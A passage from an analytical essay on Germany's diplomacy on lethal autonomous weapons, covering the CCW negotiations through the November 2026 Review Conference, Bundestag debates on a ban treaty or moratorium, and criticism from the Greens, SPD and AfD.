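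These votes were politically easy for Germany. More than 150 states supported each resolution, including, in 2023 and 2024, the United States, which did not want a treaty. On 29 October 2026 a committee of the General Assembly called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions, as Løvold reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. Germany very probably voted in favour, since it had called for negotiations the week before. Even this resolution did not specify a treaty, since an "instrument" can also be something weaker.

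The GGE in Geneva was meanwhile working on a draft, with a mandate to agree by the end of 2026 on elements of an instrument or on other possible measures. In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 states that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Germany appears to have been one of the 42, although the passage on autonomous weapons in the government's report for that year does not mention the statement. If so, this was a larger step than the votes in New York, because Germany would have been declaring in the CCW itself, where the United States and Russia could block progress, that preliminary discussion should end.

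### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE agreed on a set of elements in September 2026, but only after the United States and Russia had weakened them. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, had to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Germany did not join that proposal, but on 22 October it joined some 50 states in calling for a strict negotiating mandate, according to a Guardian report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The next day Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador in charge of the committee that would handle the matter, circulated a slower plan with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028.

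On the opening Monday, Russia objected to the agenda. It blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates negotiated informally behind closed doors. The United States proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines. About 100 states wanted binding rules, and at the start of the week a clear majority backed Schialer's plan for a protocol by 2028. Løvold's newsletter *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how the wording then changed, though it comes from an advocacy group, Lex International.

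| Stage | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a "draft protocol" by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", with new rules only "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
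| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "elaborate" instead of "negotiate"; no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

The conference adopted the final version of the decision early on Saturday 21 November. States will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons under international humanitarian law, and a group of government experts will report back in 2028. The decision does not specify whether the instrument will be binding. *Regeln für Killerroboter* (Abendzeitung, 2026), a report by the German news agency dpa, called the result a "Minimalkonsens" (minimal consensus). The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the decision a mandate to begin drafting and a significant step forward, according to a press release reproduced in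 *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

Both descriptions are fair. For the first time, the CCW's member states have told its experts to work out an instrument, rather than just options or elements for one. But the final cuts removed the words that mattered most to Germany, "prohibitions and restrictions", which correspond closely to the two tiers, a ban on some weapons and rules for others. The mandate now guarantees neither. A protocol remains possible, but so does a political declaration like the one France and Germany proposed in 2017, and any one of the 128 member states can still block either.

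Russia was the main obstacle. It reportedly rejected the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" even after the majority had given up on a guaranteed treaty. The United States and Israel also opposed binding rules, according to the Reuters report in Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Løvold blames both Russia and the United States for weakening the text, but diplomats told the Guardian that the American delegates, unlike the Russians, were trying to reach consensus.

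It is harder to establish what Germany did that week. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) relates that the Guardian listed Germany with France, the UK, South Korea, Japan and Turkey among the states that resisted a new law and favoured a non-binding agreement. But the same article counted European and NATO states among those willing to accept a protocol. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that two EU diplomats gave Politico a similar list of states resisting binding rules, which included the United States and Israel but not France or Germany. In Politico's account, France favoured a text that would be only partly binding, and Germany supported an "international instrument" but did not call for a binding protocol.

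Politico's version is probably closer to the truth, because it explains how Germany could appear to support negotiations in October and oppose a treaty in November. Germany wanted states to negotiate something but did not insist that the result be legally binding. The reports, none of which quotes a German delegate, do not say when Germany began arguing for an "instrument". In the last hours, even Austria, Ireland, Belgium and Brazil softened their demands for fear of leaving with nothing. If Germany moved with them, it made the same concession as the keenest supporters of a treaty. But if it had argued for an "instrument" from the start of the week, it helped to weaken the protocol plan while that plan still had a majority.

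## The criticism that Germany did too little, and the replies

Campaign groups, opposition parties and some politicians in the governing SPD have criticized Germany's policy since 2018. Their argument has three premises:

1. The coalition parties promised to pursue a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons.
2. Germany had stronger means of pursuing one than those it chose.
3. Germany did not use them.

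The critics conclude that Germany fell short of its pledges. Few people dispute the first premise, although the parties promised more effort in 2021 than in 2018. The third is largely a matter of record. People mainly disagree about whether the stronger measures critics have suggested would have brought a ban closer. These measures are demanding a binding treaty at once, negotiating one outside the CCW, and banning the weapons in Germany first.

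### Demanding a treaty at once

While Germany and France were proposing a political declaration, Stop Killer Robots was campaigning for a complete ban. Human Rights Watch led this coalition of non-governmental organisations, and a group called Facing Finance coordinated it in Germany. The Greens, then in opposition, brought a similar demand to parliament in June 2019 as motion 19/10637. Keul, Brugger and colleagues (2019), in *Für einen VN-Verbotsvertrag*, wanted the Bundestag to call on the government to:

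- speak out explicitly for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons;
- press for negotiations on a binding ban treaty within the CCW;
- impose a national moratorium on developing and buying such weapons until international law covered them;
- urge other EU states to declare the same moratorium;
- work towards a common EU position in favour of a comprehensive ban.

The Greens complained that Germany was proposing "lediglich" (merely) a non-binding declaration of intent, which contradicted what the government said in public. By their count, 28 states already supported a ban. The BDI, the main federation of German industry, whose members include arms manufacturers, also supported one, so the government would have risked little at home by asking for a treaty.

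The Bundestag rejected the motion on 31 January 2020, along with two related ones. The Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht* (2020) records how the parties voted:

| Motion | In favour | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19/10637 (Greens): ban treaty and moratorium | Greens, Left | CDU/CSU, SPD, AfD, FDP | None |
| 19/5895 (Greens): no money from the European Defence Fund | Greens, Left, AfD | CDU/CSU, SPD | FDP |
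| 19/9342 (Left): German moratorium and ban under international law | Left | CDU/CSU, SPD, AfD, FDP | Greens |

The AfD supported the second motion only because it opposes the European Defence Fund altogether.

In the debate, Katja Keul of the Greens told the government to stop settling for the lowest common denominator. Karl-Heinz Brunner, the SPD's spokesman on disarmament, gave the fullest reply. He said that other countries valued Germany as a mediator for its restraint, and that if it moved to one extreme of the debate, it would lose access to countries at the other. He said the 2019 consensus, apparently meaning the eleven guiding principles, was something to build on. He also objected that the Greens and the Left wanted a treaty that only states with no interest in the weapons would join.

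That last objection does not apply to the Greens' motion, which called for negotiations within the CCW, where the United States and Russia would have had to agree. The point about mediation is more serious, but later events give it little support. The United States and Russia rejected even the declaration that France and Germany had designed as a compromise. Austria had openly demanded a treaty since 2018 and still won American votes for the UN General Assembly resolutions it led in 2023 and 2024, though these committed nobody to a treaty.

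Austria did not get the treaty it wanted either, and under the consensus rule a German demand for one in 2018 or 2019 would almost certainly have failed. The demand would still have matched the pledge better, and it could have given a group of mostly smaller or non-aligned states the support of a large NATO member. It is hard to say whether it would have changed anyone's mind.

### Criticism from within the SPD

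Two SPD members of parliament had asked for more than their government was seeking, although the foreign minister, Heiko Maas, also belonged to the SPD. On 31 August 2018, as the GGE's meeting in Geneva ended, Brunner and Hitschler (2018), in *Autonome Waffensysteme international ächten*, called for "die klare Zielsetzung" (the clear aim) of negotiating a binding ban treaty. The government had gone to that meeting seeking a mandate for a political declaration. Brunner and Hitschler blamed the United States and Russia for blocking progress and did not mention Maas.

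The parliamentary group adopted the demand in a position paper a few months later. Hitschler, Brunner and Weber (2019) presented the paper in *Keine Automatisierung der Kriegsführung*, saying that a ban under international law would carry out the pledges of 2013 and 2018 "konsequent" (consistently). This implies that a declaration would not have been enough. The call for a ban under international law also brought back the reference to international law that the parties had dropped in 2018.

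A year later the SPD voted against the Greens' motion, and Brunner, who had signed both statements, spoke against it. He may have wanted a treaty eventually but thought it too early to insist on one. German coalition parties also normally vote together, so the vote is weak evidence of what SPD members thought of the idea. The statements of 2018 and 2019 are probably better evidence, and they show that the critics' reading of the pledge was also common in the SPD, which had signed it.

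In July 2018 the German government told the Greens that the CCW discussions had gained in substance but still lagged behind its political aim of moving towards a ban. Critics can fairly quote this, but the government was admitting that the forum had fallen short, without accepting any blame for that. The admission matters more because the government then needed a reason to keep pursuing its aim only in the CCW.

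### A treaty outside the CCW

States have twice gone outside the CCW to negotiate a ban on a weapon. In 1996 its members agreed only to restrict anti-personnel mines, so Canada invited interested governments to negotiate a ban, which they signed fourteen months later. Norway did the same for cluster munitions after a CCW conference failed to agree on negotiations in 2006, and states adopted a treaty banning them in 2008. Human Rights Watch has argued since at least 2022 that states should consider this route for autonomous weapons, or negotiate through the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto.

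Brunner's objection does apply to this proposal. In his speech to the Bundestag he called such an agreement "einen Vertrag der Blinden gegenüber den Sehenden", a treaty of the blind towards the sighted. States that had autonomous weapons or wanted them would stay out of it and do as they liked, and he thought those were the states Germany had to persuade.

The earlier treaties only partly fit this description. The United States, Russia and China never joined either, but Germany, France and Britain joined both and had stocks of both weapons to give up. A treaty among willing states can therefore disarm some countries that matter militarily. It may also make a weapon less acceptable elsewhere, though that effect has limits. The United States supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions in 2023, and the mine ban is losing members on NATO's eastern flank.

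The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is closer to what Brunner feared. No nuclear-armed state has joined it, and neither has Germany. A treaty on autonomous weapons might fall between that treaty and the bans on mines and cluster munitions. Armed forces had begun to think they could do without mines and cluster munitions, but they expect autonomy to become more useful. A ban on autonomous weapons would also be harder to verify, because inspectors can count mines but cannot see a drone's software.

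Staying in the CCW has also become more attractive as international cooperation has weakened. Reto Wollenmann, a Swiss diplomat, told the Swiss weekly WOZ (*Killerroboter*, 2026) that this was one of the last processes on the law of war in which the United States, China and Russia still worked with other states, which he considered valuable in itself. The United States has left the World Health Organization and the UN Human Rights Council but still takes part in the Geneva talks. Some of the strongest supporters of a ban also wanted to use the forum. *Genfer Killerroboter-Konferenz* (Fersen, 2026) reports that the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross said in August 2026 that the coming Review Conference offered the clearest available path to negotiations.

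However, keeping the military powers at the table has weakened the expert group's text. Rohrbach (2026), in *Maschine am Abzug*, reports that in September American and Russian delegates attacked wording that had seemed settled for years. The text lost, among other things, references to ethical standards and human rights, and a requirement that a person check AI-generated targets. Rohrbach argues that years of non-binding talks have not persuaded the United States, Russia, China or Israel to support a ban, and that states wanting one should therefore say so openly and begin real negotiations before time runs out.

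The case for patience was reasonable in January 2020, when the formal expert group was three years old, but it is weaker now. When Brunner said that month that states first had to agree to have any rules at all, Heike Hänsel of the Left called out, "Wann? In den nächsten zehn Jahren?" (When? In the next ten years?). Almost seven years later, the CCW has given its experts until 2028 to work out an instrument that might not be binding.

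Even so, it is harder to fault Germany for not leaving the CCW than for not demanding a treaty inside it. By the time of the Review Conference, no government had opened separate negotiations that Germany could join. Germany would have had to convene them itself, as Canada and Norway had done for other weapons, and invite states to a process that its American ally opposed. The 2018 pledge can hardly have required that. The 2021 promise to "actively advance" a ban comes closer, but that would still be a demanding reading.

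### A national law or moratorium

Germany could have passed a national law without the agreement of any other state. The government rejected such a law in 2018 on the grounds that international law already bound Germany, but existing law does not ban autonomous weapons as a class. The government also mentioned a defence ministry body that reviews whether new weapons are legal. Its reviews can stop a weapon that breaks existing law, but they do not create a new prohibition.

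The idea of a moratorium goes back to Christof Heyns, a UN human rights expert who in 2013 called on states to suspend work on these weapons. The Greens included a moratorium in their motion, and Kathrin Vogler of the Left argued in the debate that Germany could set an example by declaring one on its own. Germany had taken a similar step in April 1996, when it renounced anti-personnel mines for the Bundeswehr more than a year before the mine ban treaty was ready to sign.

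The CDU's Nikolas Löbel replied that a country has to do research and development to know what is technically possible and prevent misuse. He feared that Germany would lose its influence in international discussions if it imposed a unilateral ban. When he warned against a blanket ban on debate, research and development, the Green politician Agnieszka Brugger called out that nobody wanted that. She was right about debate and research, but the motion she had signed did ask for a halt to the development of autonomous weapons.

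Germany seems to have had little to lose from a law against the weapons it rejected, since the government said it was not researching them. For the same reason, such a law would have had limited value as an example to other states.

A law would have mattered chiefly because it would have had to define autonomous weapons. Another CDU speaker, Gisela Manderla, argued that Parliament could not sensibly deny funding to such weapons while nobody had defined them. In an earlier motion, the Greens had told the Bundestag that the coalition's own pledge obliged Germany to keep them out of the European Defence Fund, which finances joint arms projects. By June 2019, as Keul and colleagues acknowledged, negotiators had agreed to exclude them. EU legislators dealt with the problem of definition by specifying in the 2021 regulation that the fund cannot finance lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful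 human control over the selection and engagement of targets in strikes against people.

That wording leaves "meaningful" undefined, but it applies the test to decisions about targets, which the German pledges of 2018 and 2021 do not. Germany could have used it in a national law. Of the three means, a national law was the most clearly within the government's power, and the government's reason for refusing it was the weakest of the three.

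### The Greens in government

The Greens had a chance to act on their demands when they entered government with the SPD and FDP in December 2021. Annalena Baerbock became foreign minister. Keul, who had led the 2019 motion, and Tobias Lindner, who had also signed it, became ministers of state in the Foreign Office.

The new coalition carried out the first of the five demands in part. It repeated the rejection of autonomous weapons and later supported an explicit ban through the two-tier approach. But that ban was narrower than the one in the Greens' motion, which had warned against weapons that attack targets after humans can no longer intervene. In the debate, Keul had wanted states to define the necessary degree of human control before anyone designed a weapon, but the coalition agreement did not define it.

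Their record on a treaty is mixed too. Germany voted for the General Assembly's resolutions in 2023 and 2024, but unlike Austria, it did not become a leading advocate of a binding treaty. Its clearest step towards one came in September 2025, four months after the Greens left office, when it apparently endorsed the draft text as a basis for negotiations.

The coalition never declared a moratorium, so Germany was in no position to urge other EU states to declare one. EU members also did not agree on a comprehensive ban, and at the Review Conference they still disagreed about whether an agreement should be binding.

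The Greens had less freedom in government than in opposition. Both of their partners had voted against the motion less than two years before the coalition was formed. The FDP's speaker, Marcus Faber, had told parliament that machines must not select or attack targets autonomously, which is a stricter standard than the 2021 pledge. But he also wanted to keep Patriot and opposed a ban on development. Germany's delegation to the UN talks represents the defence ministry as well as the Foreign Office, and the SPD ran the defence ministry. Russia invaded Ukraine eleven weeks after the government took office, which made both a consensus with Moscow and restraint in buying weapons less likely.

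These constraints explain the missing moratorium better than they explain the cautious diplomacy. A moratorium needed the whole cabinet's agreement, but a Green foreign minister had more freedom to argue for a treaty in Geneva. If Keul's criticism of Maas was fair in 2020, much of it also applied to the ministry she helped run from 2021.

### The opposite criticism

The AfD has made the opposite criticism of the policy. In questions that the federal government answered in April 2026, it called "signifikante menschliche Kontrolle" (significant human control) a "Dogma" and complained that Germany was concentrating on ethics instead of preparing to counter enemy AI. It saw a paradox in demanding human control while wanting weapons to work at the speed of an algorithm. If a swarm attacks faster than people can respond, requiring a person to approve each shot could lead to deaths.

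This was a change of emphasis for the party. In the 2020 debate its speaker, Jan Nolte, had rejected "killer robots" outright, saying machines must never reduce human lives to data and then decide to end them. Even then he wanted research to continue, because he expected other countries to build the weapons and thought German soldiers had to know how to fight them.

The government denied the danger, and said that the Bundeswehr weighs the risks of not using AI as well as those of using it. The AfD's objection is weak against the pledges themselves, because they do not restrict automatic air defences. It would be stronger against the strict rules that many campaigners want for other weapons. An exception for defences against incoming munitions would deal with the swarm example, but requiring a person to approve every target would still slow down Germany's own attacks. Critics who want this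 requirement have to accept slower attacks and argue that they are justified because people would still make the decision to kill.

### Verdicts in November 2026

A few days before the Review Conference, Human Rights Watch's *Menschenrechtsorganisationen fordern weltweites Abkommen zum Umgang mit autonomen Waffen* (2026) warned that civilians would remain unprotected if states failed to act decisively. According to dpa's *Regeln für Killerroboter*, Stop Killer Robots called the conference's result the lowest common denominator. Thomas Küchenmeister of Facing Finance, the campaign's spokesman in Germany, described the mandate as "wachsweich" (soft as wax) and said that it showed no ambition to ban the weapons soon. He added that human control hardly exists when soldiers have only seconds to check what an AI proposes.

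These verdicts concern the conference, where Russia was the main obstacle. But Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told dpa that "manche Leute" (some people) were hiding behind Russia. This is easy in a forum that decides by consensus, because a government that dislikes a treaty can keep quiet while another blocks it. Meyer named nobody, and dpa listed the United States, Israel, Belarus and Britain among those with reservations about committing to a binding treaty.

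Germany was not on that list. According to dpa, it had argued before the conference for a legally binding treaty that would ban fully autonomous weapons and set conditions for others. This was close to what the Greens had demanded in 2019, though with a narrower ban. During the conference, however, the German delegation made clear that it would accept less to avoid blocking a consensus. This helps explain why other reports placed Germany among the states lukewarm about a treaty.

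The concession probably did not decide the outcome, since Russia was still rejecting much weaker wording in the final hours. But it fits the pattern critics had complained about since 2018. Germany supported a ban in principle, adjusted its demands to what opponents might accept, and still got neither a ban nor a promise to negotiate one.
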